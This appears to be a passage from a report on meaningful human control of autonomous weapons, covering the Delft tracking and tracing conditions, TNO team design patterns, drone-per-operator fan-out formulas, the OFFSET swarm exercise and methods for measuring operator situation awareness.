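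Tracing can fail even when investigators can name everyone involved. For example, a weapon might monitor a road and propose vehicles to attack. The engineers know that its software misidentifies ambulances as army vans in snow, but not where the army will use it. The commander knows that ambulances use the road, but nobody has told her about the weakness. The operator has orders to approve whatever the software proposes. If the weapon destroys an ambulance, each of them will have had only part of the necessary understanding.

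A weapon can also meet one condition and fail the other. A commander who knows that the radar munition ignores clinics and launches it near one anyway is clearly responsible. This meets the tracing condition, but the munition still fails the tracking condition because it does not respond to the reason for sparing civilians.

### Four properties for designers

The two conditions leave a designer with practical questions, such as whose reasons are relevant and whether the machine has to recognise them. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a Delft group of engineers, computer scientists, philosophers and designers, answered with four properties, which they illustrated with automated cars and with software that scores job applicants on video. The example here is instead an invented armed robot that guards a supply road near a village.

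The designer begins by defining a *moral operational design domain*. Car engineers already specify an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and traffic in which a car can drive itself. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add the circumstances in which a system *ought* to operate. The robot may recognise vehicles in rain and darkness, but the designers might decide that it should not patrol on market days, when villagers fill the road. To find these limits, designers map the people, objects and relationships in the area, study earlier cases and interview those affected. They then build in the limits they can, for example by geofencing, which keeps a machine inside a boundary on a map. Moral limits are the hardest to build in because people disagree about them and many cannot be quantified. People must therefore be able to decide when the system should depart from its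 limits, and whether to use it at all.

People and machines also need *compatible representations* of the task and of each other. In a car, the driver may believe the automation is in control when it is leaving control to the driver. With the robot, a soldier might take "hostile" to mean someone preparing to attack, while the software applies the label to anyone carrying a long metal object. A farmer with a pipe would appear on the screen as hostile. The designer decides what information the soldiers and the software need about each other, makes the robot's behaviour easy to observe and predict, trains the soldiers, and checks the software's assumptions about people against how people behave. A tester could have the soldiers and the software label the same 100 scenes and count how often their labels differ.

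The third property concerns *ability and authority*. Following earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues, it requires that:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

The rule means that nobody should have authority over a task they cannot perform, or responsibility for one they have no authority over. It does not treat ability, authority and responsibility as amounts on a common scale. A soldier with a stop button has the authority to prevent a shot, but if the alert sounds half a second before the robot fires, the soldier cannot prevent it and should not be blamed. The designer measures what soldiers can do in the time available, then either gives them an earlier alert or assigns the responsibility to someone else. These measurements need repeating, because soldiers lose skills they rarely use and the robot will operate in conditions that differ from its training data.

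Finally, *explicit links* must connect the machine's actions to human decisions. The forward link requires people who make a decision with moral consequences to know at the time that they are responsible for it. The backward link lets an investigator readily trace any outcome back to the decisions that led to it. Designers therefore record decisions and the reasons for them, and break broad values down into requirements. For the robot, "protect villagers" could become "do not fire at people carrying tools", and then "show the soldier a camera image before each shot". An auditor could choose 20 shots from an exercise and check whether the records show who approved the robot's settings and what that person knew. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, but they think the tracing cannot be inspected without it.

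In their view, a system that completely lacks even one of the four properties is not under meaningful human control, but a system with all four may still fall short. Each property is a matter of degree, and they leave open how much of each is enough in a given context. They also point out that people can control a system and still deliberately use it unethically. If the robot's commander orders it to fire on villagers, it is clear who is responsible, but the act is still a crime.

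### Control by people at a distance

The soldier beside the robot is only one of the people who influence it. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, compared work on defence, automated driving and healthcare and derived nine principles that apply to any autonomous system. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The others are to:

- distinguish people close to the operation from those at a distance;
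- consider the whole system, including its parts and how they interact;
- use the principles both to design systems and to evaluate them;
- keep updating the technology and the people who use it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how the person and the machine share control;
- include backups in case control fails.

Calvert notes that the last of these is missing from existing theory.

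His framework places the machine and its user at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Designers, manufacturers, trainers and the environment come next, followed by government, regulators and society. To apply it, an analyst identifies these parts, examines who can influence the machine from nearby and from a distance, and then assesses the tracing and tracking conditions.

The main addition is an account of how control changes after a system enters service. Users learn from experience, and designers or regulators can change the software, the training or the rules. Calvert also counts machine learning during use as a way to improve a system. In a weapon, such learning could just as easily reduce control. If the robot learns from every patrol, a soldier's expectations of it and the results of its approval tests may both be out of date within a week.

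The framework's tracing condition can be scored, at least for cars. Calvert reports that he and his colleagues developed a model for automated driving that estimates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control and produces a tracing score. Tracking is harder to measure because the relevant reasons come from many people, and someone has to define and validate them for each system. Research on measuring both conditions continues, and Calvert expects the methods to differ by field.

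A tracing score for a weapon would have to reflect the requirement that at least one person has all the necessary qualities. The table uses the earlier example of the weapon that mistook an ambulance for an army van. Its marks out of ten are invented, and the scoring method is not Calvert's formula.

| Person | Knows the weapon's limits | Understands their own responsibility | Can intervene | Lowest mark |
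|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Commander | 2 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Each person is only as well placed as their lowest mark, so the tracing score should be the highest number in the last column, which is 3. Taking the best mark in each column instead would give 9, 9 and 8 and wrongly make the group look excellent. The easiest improvement would be to teach the commander about the weapon's limits. If her first mark rose from 2 to 7, the score would also rise to 7.

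Verdiesen and colleagues (2021), whose work Calvert summarises, thought that discussions of meaningful human control concentrated too much on the operator and the weapon. Their Comprehensive Human Oversight framework combines three layers with three periods, which gives nine places to look for control. It treats accountability as a form of control, in which someone is accountable to a superior if the superior can control them. The table applies the framework to the armed robot.

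| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governance** | The ministry decides where such robots may operate and who is responsible | Senior officers can suspend their use | An outside body reviews what happened and can impose penalties |
| **People and technology** | Soldiers learn the robot's limits and choose its settings | Soldiers understand what the robot is doing and can intervene | Soldiers and commanders examine its behaviour and account for it |
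| **Technology** | Engineers build in boundaries and a stop function | The robot stays within its boundaries and reports its status | Its records show what it detected and why it fired |

The last column is the most useful addition, because most of the requirements in NATO's draft concern what happens up to the moment of the attack. If a robot gave its soldiers plenty of time and information but kept no record of why it fired, investigators would struggle to hold anyone to account. Calvert responds that later work on meaningful human control already covers institutions and society, so some of the criticism behind the framework no longer applies.

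### TNO's rule on moral decisions

*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues at TNO (2023), starts from the rule that only people make moral decisions. A moral decision is one that affects human values such as life, privacy or freedom, and it includes a decision to do nothing or to let somebody else decide. A machine may carry out a moral decision that a person has already made. People must also have enough time and information to make these decisions, or they become scapegoats for bad design.

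The difficulty is distinguishing between carrying out a decision and making one. A guided torpedo that hits the ship its crew selected is carrying out the crew's decision. A naval mine that waits for a ship with a particular sound has a less exact instruction, and an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat has a looser one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that there is no clear boundary between these cases, and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. Two assessors applying the rule to the same mine could therefore disagree.

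Their method has three phases, which designers repeat as they learn more. In the analysis phase, designers study the technology, its context and the moral risks. They may also give the people concerned a morally difficult task to find out which values are at stake. In the design phase, they choose how to divide the work between people and machines. They generally try to have people make moral decisions earlier, when there is time to think, and keep real-time control for late changes. In the evaluation phase, they check the result. The researchers tried some of these methods with military users in a case study of soldiers and robots on a search and rescue task.

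In a summary of this work, van Diggelen (2023) explains that evaluation is difficult because human control is a relation between people, technology and context, so an inspector cannot find it inside a weapon the way they could find a banned chemical. He suggests restricting some machines by context instead, for example by allowing armed land robots on open battlefields but not in cities. An inspector could check such a restriction more easily, because it depends on where the robot is rather than on what its operator understands.

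### Five team design patterns

TNO's main design tool is the team design pattern, a reusable description of how people and machines share a job. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) proposes five patterns for military use. They differ in what people control (actions, goals or joint work), when they control it and who does so. Each of these has three options, which gives 27 possible combinations. The five patterns represent the kinds of system most often debated.

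| Pattern | Time | Attention | Competence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Real-time control | During the action | One person follows events throughout | Situation awareness, including moral and legal aspects | A soldier flies a small reconnaissance drone |
| 2. Distributed real-time control | During the action, including time to share information | Each person follows part of the situation | Good communication, so that the team as a whole has the full picture | A pilot, sensor operator, mission coordinator and intelligence analyst operate a Reaper drone |
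| 3. Prior control | Hours or days before the action | None during the action | Ability to anticipate every morally important situation | An operator sends an Israeli Harpy munition to find and destroy a type of radar |
| 4. Goal-based control | Before the action | None during the action | Anticipation, plus an understanding of how the system turns a goal into actions | An attacker gives a small armed drone a photograph of a face |
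| 5. Human-machine teaming | Throughout the mission, with breaks | Intermittent, but always ready to step in | Justified trust, built up through working together | Two soldiers and two dog-shaped robots search a house |

The armed drone comes from *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film made to warn about such weapons, and the house search is also fictional. The paper describes the fifth pattern as infeasible for now because AI is not yet good enough at teamwork.

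Under the third pattern, anticipation covers what the drone may encounter as well as its route. In one of their examples, an operator sends a drone to photograph a village and chooses a path that avoids sacred buildings. If the drone comes across a funeral procession the operator had not considered, the operator may have lost meaningful control, even though the drone is following its instructions exactly. In Delft terms, the drone no longer tracks the operator's reason for choosing that route.

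Comparing the Harpy with the face-hunting drone shows how to use the patterns to judge a weapon. The Harpy spends up to two hours searching for a radar with a specified signal, and its designers did not intend it for cities. Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that its operator can be in control because the operator has to predict what will happen over at most two hours. They reject the drone because its operator would have to know whether it attacks people in a crowd, how it deals with lookalikes and what it does when a face is partly hidden. Trusting the manufacturer and the agency that certified the drone would not help, because both are too far from the attack to have made the moral decision, and the operator would not have made it either.

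Their verdict on the Harpy depends on where the operator uses it. A radar on a truck can reach a village in much less than two hours, and the munition would attack the radar there. The two-hour limit therefore gives the operator control in an empty region but perhaps not in a populated one.

The paper advises designers to use a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason, such as a fast operation, a need for radio silence, poor communications or a large number of machines. Higher patterns need more complex technology and make it harder to say who is responsible. Dangerous and unpredictable tasks call for lower patterns. A mission can easily give reasons for both, for example when an enemy jams communications in a crowded city. Real-time control would then be impossible and prior control unreliable, so none of the first four patterns would provide meaningful control. If the fifth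 is not feasible either, the patterns imply that the commander should not use the weapon there.

### The triage experiment

TNO has also studied how people experience control when they share moral decisions with a machine. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated pandemic in which experienced ambulance nurses played a doctor doing triage with a software agent. Nurse and agent together had to send each patient to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home, with too few beds to follow the medical guidelines every time.

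The nurses tried three ways of dividing the work, which gave the agent different amounts of autonomy. In one, the agent only advised and the nurse made every decision. The agent's explanations could include how confident it was, which facts had influenced it and why it preferred one choice to another. The nurses thought aloud as they worked and answered questions in structured interviews.

They found the task believable. They felt in control of whether the team acted morally when they could quickly see the consequences of a decision, but felt less in control and less responsible when the consequences came much later. They made little use of the agent's explanations during the task, possibly because they were under time pressure or trusted the agent too much, but afterwards they said the explanations were useful.

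The finding about delay raises a doubt about prior control, in which consequences usually come long after the decision. The comparison between prior control and planting a garden depends on people still feeling responsible months later. The nurses' experience suggests that they may not, unless someone shows them the results. For instance, a commander who sets a weapon's limits on Monday could be required to review on Friday what it did. The evidence is limited, though, because this was an exploratory study of nurses in a simulation, and it recorded what they felt, not whether they could have changed the outcome.

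Van der Waa and colleagues propose measuring whether people feel in control, whether the team's behaviour follows explicit ethical guidelines, such as rules of engagement, and whether it matches people's own moral values. These measures could still miss nominal control, such as a gun with a stop button that is not connected to anything. If the gun happens to work well throughout a trial, the crew will feel in control, its behaviour will comply with the rules and everyone will approve of the outcome. Testers would also have to deliberately make the gun choose a wrong target and see whether the crew can stop it.

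### Whether anyone can test responsiveness to reasons

Critics of the Delft account can object that responsiveness to moral reasons, unlike seconds and error rates, cannot be measured. Calvert's difficulty with scoring tracking supports this objection. Yet the original condition seems to require measurement. The interview study *Many roads lead to Rome* quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as saying that a system should "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the relevant reasons. Another work on the Delft account, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, treats tracking as a matter of degree.

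Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, propose a way to make meaningful human control testable. A team that includes lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaigners identifies the risks of unintended harm from one system in one context and writes down the goals and values that apply. The team then checks, for example by simulation, whether the system keeps harm to an acceptable level across many situations. It repeats this process throughout the system's life.

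They illustrate the approach with a UN compound under attack from small armed drones. Refugees are walking towards the compound, and a drone shot down above them could kill people. The commander uses the picture from a camera drone to avoid this, until she loses it. She then has to choose between firing without it, holding fire, and switching the defence system to automatic. She chooses automatic, which still receives the camera drone's data and avoids attacking drones above people, but is less accurate than a skilled operator.

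Testers could turn this case into a measure of tracking by using pairs of scenarios that differ in only one fact. In 100 pairs, the fact is morally relevant: whether there are refugees below the drone. In another 100, it is irrelevant, such as the drone's colour. The system should change its behaviour in the first set but not in the second, so a system that never fires would fail the first set. A project might require the right result in at least 95 pairs of each set.

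The test depends on the team agreeing about what the system should do. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues describe a situation reported by an American colonel who fought in Afghanistan. Taliban fighters are shooting at soldiers from the roof of an apartment building, and nobody knows whether there are families inside. The soldiers can destroy the building, try to enter it or withdraw. If a panel of ten experienced people splits evenly over such a case, the testers have no right answer to score the system against. They could set the case aside and require the system to leave such decisions to a person. The number of cases they set aside would also be informative. If the panel splits over 40 of 100 realistic scenarios, the weapon should not operate in that setting without someone who can decide.

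The choice of panel also affects the result. Elands and colleagues admit that no institution yet exists to judge whether a team represents everyone it should. Officers might accept a risk to the refugees that the refugees would reject, so a system could score highly with one group and poorly with the other. The objection is therefore partly right. Testers can measure how closely a weapon follows a stated set of values, but not whether those values are right.

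A high score would also not satisfy everyone who wants humans to make the decisions. For attacks that are too fast for people to respond to, Elands and colleagues would express values in a mathematical "harm model" that the machine applies by itself. A fixed ban on firing above people fits the rule that machines make no moral decisions, because people made that decision beforehand. But a machine that weighs the danger to the refugees against the danger to the compound is hard to describe as only carrying out orders, even if it always chooses what the panel would have chosen.

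### What a time limit leaves out

NATO's six dimensions describe whether people can make an informed choice in time. A crew could meet its time requirement in 95% of trials, at a comfortable workload, even if no one has decided who is responsible for the other 5%. The Dutch conditions require this to be decided, but they do not specify how much time or information the responsible person needs.

The rule about ability, authority and responsibility connects the two approaches. Thresholds for time, understanding and workload measure a person's ability, and the rule limits how much responsibility that person can fairly bear. A project could combine the two approaches in a requirement like this: "For each foreseeable type of wrong attack, the project names a person who is responsible for preventing it. Before deployment, that person demonstrates knowledge of the relevant weakness and has the authority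 and time to act on it." An assessor could check that a person is named, test that person's knowledge and run a trial of the action.

In the F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director whom an Army board wanted to reprimand apparently did not know the firing mode, so under the Dutch rule he carried more responsibility than his ability justified. Some of that responsibility belonged to the people who had trained him and to those who had combined automatic mode with launchers on standby. But if none of them understood that readying a launcher could make it fire, the tracing condition failed altogether, and a reprimand could not have fixed that. To name a responsible person before the new arrangement began, commanders would have had to ask what a launcher in automatic mode does when someone orders it to ready.

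## How many drones one operator can supervise

Even a well-trained operator with a working stop button cannot prevent a wrong attack while busy with another drone. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, noted that it then took several people to operate one unmanned vehicle, and that the Pentagon wanted one person to operate several. A maximum ratio of drones to operators would be a convenient requirement because an inspector can count both, but it protects human control only if operators can still give each drone enough attention in time to prevent a wrong attack.

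### The fan-out formula

Fan-out is the number of robots or drones one operator can handle at an acceptable standard. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from neglect tolerance, which is how long a user can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an agreed threshold. Their example is a simple robot that drives in the direction its user sets and stops when it meets a tree or rock. Its performance is its speed towards a target. The longer the user ignores the robot, the more likely it is to have stopped, so its average performance falls. Its neglect tolerance is the time that average takes to drop below the threshold.

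Suppose that a drone can fly for 120 seconds before it needs attention, and that the operator then needs 30 seconds to deal with it. The drone takes up 30 of every 150 seconds, or a fifth of the operator's time, so one operator could handle five such drones. In general:

fan-out = (neglect tolerance + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect tolerance ÷ interaction time + 1

With these figures, the result is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5 drones. While the first drone flies by itself for 120 seconds, the operator can spend 30 seconds on each of the other four, then return to the first just as it needs attention again.

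Both inputs depend on more than the drone itself. In the robot example, denser trees shorten the neglect tolerance. A slower robot has a longer neglect tolerance, but it also takes longer to reach the target. Olsen and Goodrich found that users often intervened before the robot stopped, because they could see it heading into a dead end. A user who distrusts the robot will intervene even sooner. Interaction time is hard to observe because most of the effort goes into thinking rather than pressing buttons. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* calculates interaction effort from measurements of fan-out and the time a robot stays active.

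An experimenter can measure fan-out by adding robots until the results stop improving, or by giving the operator too many robots and counting how many, on average, are working above the threshold. The first method can mislead because results may stop improving for reasons unrelated to the operator. For example, a third robot adds nothing if there are only two targets, and robots that start close together get in one another's way.

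### Waiting for attention

The basic formula assumes that the operator notices every problem at once and never has two to deal with at the same time. Cummings and Mitchell corrected this by adding waiting time to the divisor:

fan-out = neglect tolerance ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone waits an average of 30 seconds for attention, the number one operator can supervise falls from five to three (120 ÷ 60 + 1). A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realise that the drone needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but Cummings and Mitchell count this thinking time as part of interaction time.

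An average wait can hide dangerous delays. Suppose a jammer disrupts all five drones at once, when each is 100 seconds from a village it must not enter. The operator redirects them one after another, taking 30 seconds for each. The average wait before the operator starts on a drone is 60 seconds, but the last drone waits 120. The operator redirects three drones in time, and the other two reach the village first.

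Drones sometimes need attention at the same time even when their problems are unrelated. The table shows what happens when each drone needs attention at random, using the same averages of 120 and 30 seconds. Both times are assumed to follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones occasional.

| Drones | Time the operator is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait over all requests |
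|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 38% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 69% | 55% | 24 seconds |
| 5 | 80% | 69% | 37 seconds |

Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that measure, one operator can just manage four of these drones, but not five.

The corrected formula is supposed to predict the number of drones from waiting time, but the table shows that waiting time itself depends on the number of drones. Entering the 14-second wait from the first row gives a fan-out of 3.7, while the 37-second wait from the last row gives 2.8. A tester who reports a fan-out should therefore also report how many drones the operators had during the measurement.

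### Twelve people with four armed drones each

Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays in a simulated mission to destroy enemy air defences. Each of the 12 participants supervised four armed drones. Nine were military officers or officers in training, and nine had piloting experience, but none had operated drones on real missions. They trained for up to two hours and had to pass a practice mission. They then completed two 30-minute sessions that ran several times faster than real time. The easier session had seven events that required a change of plan, and the harder one had 13.

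The drones flew planned routes by themselves. The participants watched their progress, changed the plan when threats or targets changed, and answered questions from a simulated superior. The versions of the software differed in how the drones came to fire, and three participants used each version.

| Version | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Manual | Showed the schedule as a table of text |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline |
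| Active | Added warnings of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them |
| Superactive | Showed the timeline, and armed and fired by itself unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds |

Loss of situation awareness caused the longest delays, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 for interaction and 35 for queues. Typically, a participant forgot to fire and left a drone circling, or let a drone fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it. Including waiting time reduced the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software.

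The active version did badly in the harder session. Participants became so absorbed in smoothing out the busy periods the computer had predicted that they lost track of what the drones were doing. Cummings and Mitchell concluded that participants were not effectively controlling even the four drones they had. A designer could not have learned from the formula that a feature meant to reduce workload would make supervision worse.

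The superactive version lost the least capacity, 36%. But it gave operators only limited time to veto each attack, an arrangement that Sharkey judged unacceptable. Choosing a design by the number of drones per operator would tend to favour this version, in which people make the fewest decisions. The experiment measured delays, so it does not show how many wrong shots the participants would have vetoed.

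Cummings and Mitchell warned against generalising from so few people. Because everyone had four drones, the experiment could not show how many drones it would have taken for performance to break down under each version. In earlier simulations they cite, one operator's limit ranged from one to 12 aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, depending on how much the vehicles did by themselves. The formula also assumes identical vehicles with independent tasks. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a later simulation in which one operator directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles against several enemies at once while protecting an asset. A single average for neglect tolerance would mean little in that simulation.

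### One commander and a hundred robots

Julie Adams, a robotics researcher at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that earlier studies had found workload rising with the number of ground robots, often hurting performance. Her later work in OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, appeared to avoid this problem. The programme held six field exercises at Army urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the last exercise, in November 2021, and conclude that one person can.

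The swarm consisted of small, cheap drones and ground robots, along with simulated vehicles that the commander could direct in the same way. The commander worked in a building with no view of the swarm and saw the town as a three-dimensional model through a virtual reality headset. The mission was to gather information, find an important target and secure it. The two people who took turns as commander had both helped develop the system.

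The size of the swarm depends on how one counts it. On 16 November, one commander had 91 real vehicles ready and deployed 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. After the team added 30 simulated vehicles, the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, though not all at once. The next day, a commander had more than 100 vehicles carrying out orders at the same time, but they were all simulated. The largest swarm, on 18 November, had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared it. The claim that one person controlled 100 robots is therefore true in some senses, but it does not mean that one person had 100 real robots in action at once.

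The team estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and background noise, and counted 60 or more on a 100-point scale as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in overload. This figure is approximate. The task relied heavily on vision, but the headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average visual workload from a model of a different supervision task. The estimates would therefore have missed any sharp rise in the commander's visual workload. The noise meter also malfunctioned on every shift. However, stress probably made some estimates too high, because it raises heart and breathing rates.

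Some periods were also much busier than the average suggests. On 16 November, 16% of the workload estimates from the first 35 minutes were in the overload range, as the commander tried to keep as many vehicles as possible moving for the visitors. The longest continuous overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the network had been failing and the commander was struggling to send orders to just 30 simulated vehicles. This was harder than managing 100 vehicles with a working system, so a ratio that operators can handle in good conditions may be too high when something goes wrong.

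The ratio of one commander to 100 robots also leaves out most of the people involved, because it counts only the person who gave the orders. Other team members watched for safety problems, changed batteries, set up the software that distributed orders, and relayed messages between the commander and the rest of the team. An army that planned its staffing on that ratio would have too few people.

### What an order to a group controls

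The OFFSET commanders could direct so many vehicles because they rarely directed them individually. They gave orders called tactics, such as surveying a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby. engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024) quotes Adams comparing this to a quarterback in American football, who picks a play and makes small adjustments. The opening plan on 16 November contained eight tactics, each for several vehicles. When vehicles are directed in groups, interaction time depends mainly on the number of groups. An operator who can handle five groups supervises 50 drones if each group contains ten, and 100 if each contains twenty.

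But the commander controls less about each vehicle. When ordering a survey, the commander chooses the building and the start time, and the software chooses the drones and their routes. This is harmless when any of ten drones could photograph the same wall. With armed drones, an order to attack the army trucks in a square would also leave the software to decide which objects are army trucks. In TNO's terms, the commander has moved from real-time to goal-based control. If a person must approve each target, the work again grows with the number of targets, however few groups there are.

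At OFFSET, one commander could not always leave the choice of drones to the software. Some shifts mixed simulated drones with real ones, and the software would assign either kind to an order. A real drone taking off unexpectedly could have endangered the safety crew in the launch area, so the commander had to pick out the simulated drones individually, and later described feeling "red lined" when that kind of work was continual. Group orders saved attention only when a wrong choice by the software could not hurt anyone, which would not be true of many choices involving armed drones.

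The exercise also left out the hardest part of a strike decision, which is judging whether a person is a fighter. Tags similar to barcodes represented civilians, enemy fighters and explosives, and each vehicle looked up the meaning of any tag its camera read. The results are good evidence that one trained person can move a large swarm around a town, but not that the same person could decide whom it should attack.

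### What a published ratio should state

Neither Directive 3000.09, nor JSP 936, nor NATO's draft requirements sets a maximum number of drones per operator. A programme or manufacturer can therefore choose both the ratio and the method of counting. To compare two ratios, a buyer would need to know:

- how many real drones were in action at the same time;
- how many people it took to keep them there;
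- which decisions the operator made about each drone, and how often;
- who the operators were, and who ran the trial.

The last item separates a maker's claim from an independent result. The people who built the OFFSET swarm also commanded it and reported the results, and each commander typically used the interface for three to eight hours a week. Ordinary soldiers might manage far fewer vehicles. Adams and colleagues do at least publish their counts, their equipment failures and the overload in each shift, so outsiders can question the headline figure in a way they can't with a number in an advertisement. Better evidence would come from outside evaluators testing crews who had not helped to build the system.

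A ratio can also become outdated quickly. Better software may let a drone avoid obstacles and change its route without help, which increases its neglect tolerance and therefore the fan-out, but it does not necessarily shorten the time a person needs to decide whether a vehicle is a lawful target. As drones need less help with flying, strike decisions will take up a larger share of the operator's work, and ratios from surveillance missions will become a worse guide to armed ones.

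### Ethical neglect tolerance

Neglect tolerance usually means how long an operator can ignore a drone before its performance falls below a threshold. This measure can miss moral risks, because a drone that has mistaken a school bus for an army truck may still fly towards it perfectly. Christopher Miller's ethical neglect tolerance is instead the interval, or the change in context, within which the chance of a defined moral hazard stays below an agreed threshold.

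Suppose a drone searches a road for army trucks and may attack any it finds. The hazard is an attack on a civilian vehicle. On average, a civilian vehicle that resembles an army truck passes every five hours, and the drone misidentifies one in ten of them, so it would wrongly attack one about every 50 hours. If the project accepts a one in 1,000 chance of a wrong attack between checks by the operator, the ethical neglect tolerance is 50 hours ÷ 1,000, or three minutes. With 30 seconds for each check, the basic formula gives a fan-out of 180 ÷ 30 + 1 = 7.

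On market day, ten times as many of these vehicles use the road. With the same drone and operator, the tolerance falls to 18 seconds and the fan-out to 1.6, so the operator can supervise only one drone. A change in context can also end the tolerance early, for example when the drone follows a truck from open country into a village. The operator would then have to look at once, even if the last check was ten seconds earlier, so the drone has to detect the change and alert the operator.

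Frequent checks are useful only if they prevent wrong attacks. An operator could look at the screen 20 times in an hour and never notice the school bus. In that case, limiting the chance of a wrong attack to one in 1,000 per three minutes still allows a 2% chance over the hour. The project therefore needs a second limit for the whole mission, and a trial to test whether the checks reveal mistakes.

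The data are hard to obtain because the hazard is rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance of a wrong attack in a three-minute interval is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 intervals without one, or 150 hours of searching. Testers could fly the drone unarmed and record which vehicles it would have attacked, but someone would then have to establish what each vehicle was. The result would apply only to similar roads, traffic and weather. In a war, civilians may flee along roads that were empty during the test, and enemy soldiers may use civilian vehicles.

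The project could instead measure the traffic and the error rate separately and multiply them, as the example does. This takes fewer flights, but it gives the wrong answer if the two rise together. A crowded road may have more civilian vehicles and hide parts of them from the camera, making each one harder to identify. People must also decide whether one in 1,000 is an acceptable risk, preferably before they know how many drones each operator would be allowed.

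### A limit on decisions as well as drones

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the workable ratio depends on the mission. Suppose that an operator can spend 70% of each hour, or 2,520 seconds, on supervising drones. Group orders take up 12 seconds per drone per hour, and each strike decision takes two minutes. The largest number of drones is then:

2,520 ÷ (12 + 120 × strike decisions per drone per hour)

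| Mission | Strike decisions per drone per hour | Most drones per operator | Total strike decisions per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance only | 0 | 210 | 0 |
| Few targets | 0.1 | 105 | About 10 |
| Regular targets | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Many targets | 4 | 5 | 20 |

The same operator using the same software can supervise from five to 210 drones. That operator can make at most 21 strike decisions an hour, because 21 decisions of two minutes each would take all 2,520 seconds. For armed drones, a limit on decisions is therefore more useful than a limit on drones alone.

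An hourly limit caps only the average rate of requests, so the requirement must also cover surges. If three drones request a decision together, the third waits four minutes before the operator begins to consider its target. A project might write: "On this mission, one trained operator may supervise up to 19 drones of this type, with no more than 15 strike requests an hour and no more than two at a time. Any drone that has not received a decision holds fire." Without the second sentence, a drone could attack while waiting for a decision, and the operator would have only nominal control over it.

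Testers could check this by giving trained crews the highest permitted rate of requests, including some for wrong targets and some that arrive in pairs. As in the Patriot assessment, the crews would have to reject wrong targets as well as approve right ones. The trial should last as long as a real shift, because a crew that passes in the first half-hour may fail later. On 16 November, the OFFSET commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 on a 100-point scale in about two hours.

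A fixed ratio of drones to operators can serve as a requirement only for a stated task and tempo, together with a limit on strike decisions. There is a reasonable case for one, since an inspector could check it without access to secret software and a programme could not easily redefine it after a bad test. But operators can meet a ratio without having any real control. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was supervising a single battery, which would satisfy almost any ratio, yet lacked the information to recognise the mistake. A ratio strict enough to protect civilians on a crowded road would also be needlessly strict for drones photographing an empty coast.

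When a mission becomes busier than the requirement allows, the commander has to recall some drones or add an operator. The evidence from OFFSET on adding an operator is limited. On 18 November, the two commanders divided the town into west and east, and the one whose workload the team measured was never in overload. But neither could see the other's orders until they were issued, and towards the end both were sending vehicles to the eastern side. If the drones were armed, each operator might assume that the other was checking a target there. An army needs to establish who decides on each target before it assumes that a second operator doubles its capacity.

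## Measuring situation awareness, workload and trust in weapon experiments

A limit of 15 strike requests an hour protects people on the ground only if operators still recognise wrong targets at that rate. To check this, testers have to measure what operators know, how hard they are working and how much they rely on the machine. Psychologists have instruments for all three, many of them from aviation. Each gives a number that a project could write into a requirement, but a crew can score well on most of them and still approve a wrong attack.

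### What the crew knows

The pause-and-question test described earlier for the ship's gun is usually called SAGAT, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed it in the 1980s for fighter pilots. Testers freeze the simulation at moments the operators cannot predict and question them. They then check the answers against the simulation's record, which lets them identify operators who are confident but mistaken.

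The scores need a correction for guessing. Suppose crews answer 70 of 100 friend-or-foe questions correctly. Guessing alone would get about 50 right, so the share they knew is closer to (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 40%.

Freezing a simulation to question operators tests their memory, and good operators may not memorise a detail they can find on the screen at a glance. Crews also learn from the questions what the testers care about. After two questions about the firing mode, everyone will watch it. The test also covers only what its author thought to ask. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, it would have exposed the danger only if someone had asked headquarters staff which mode the batteries were in.

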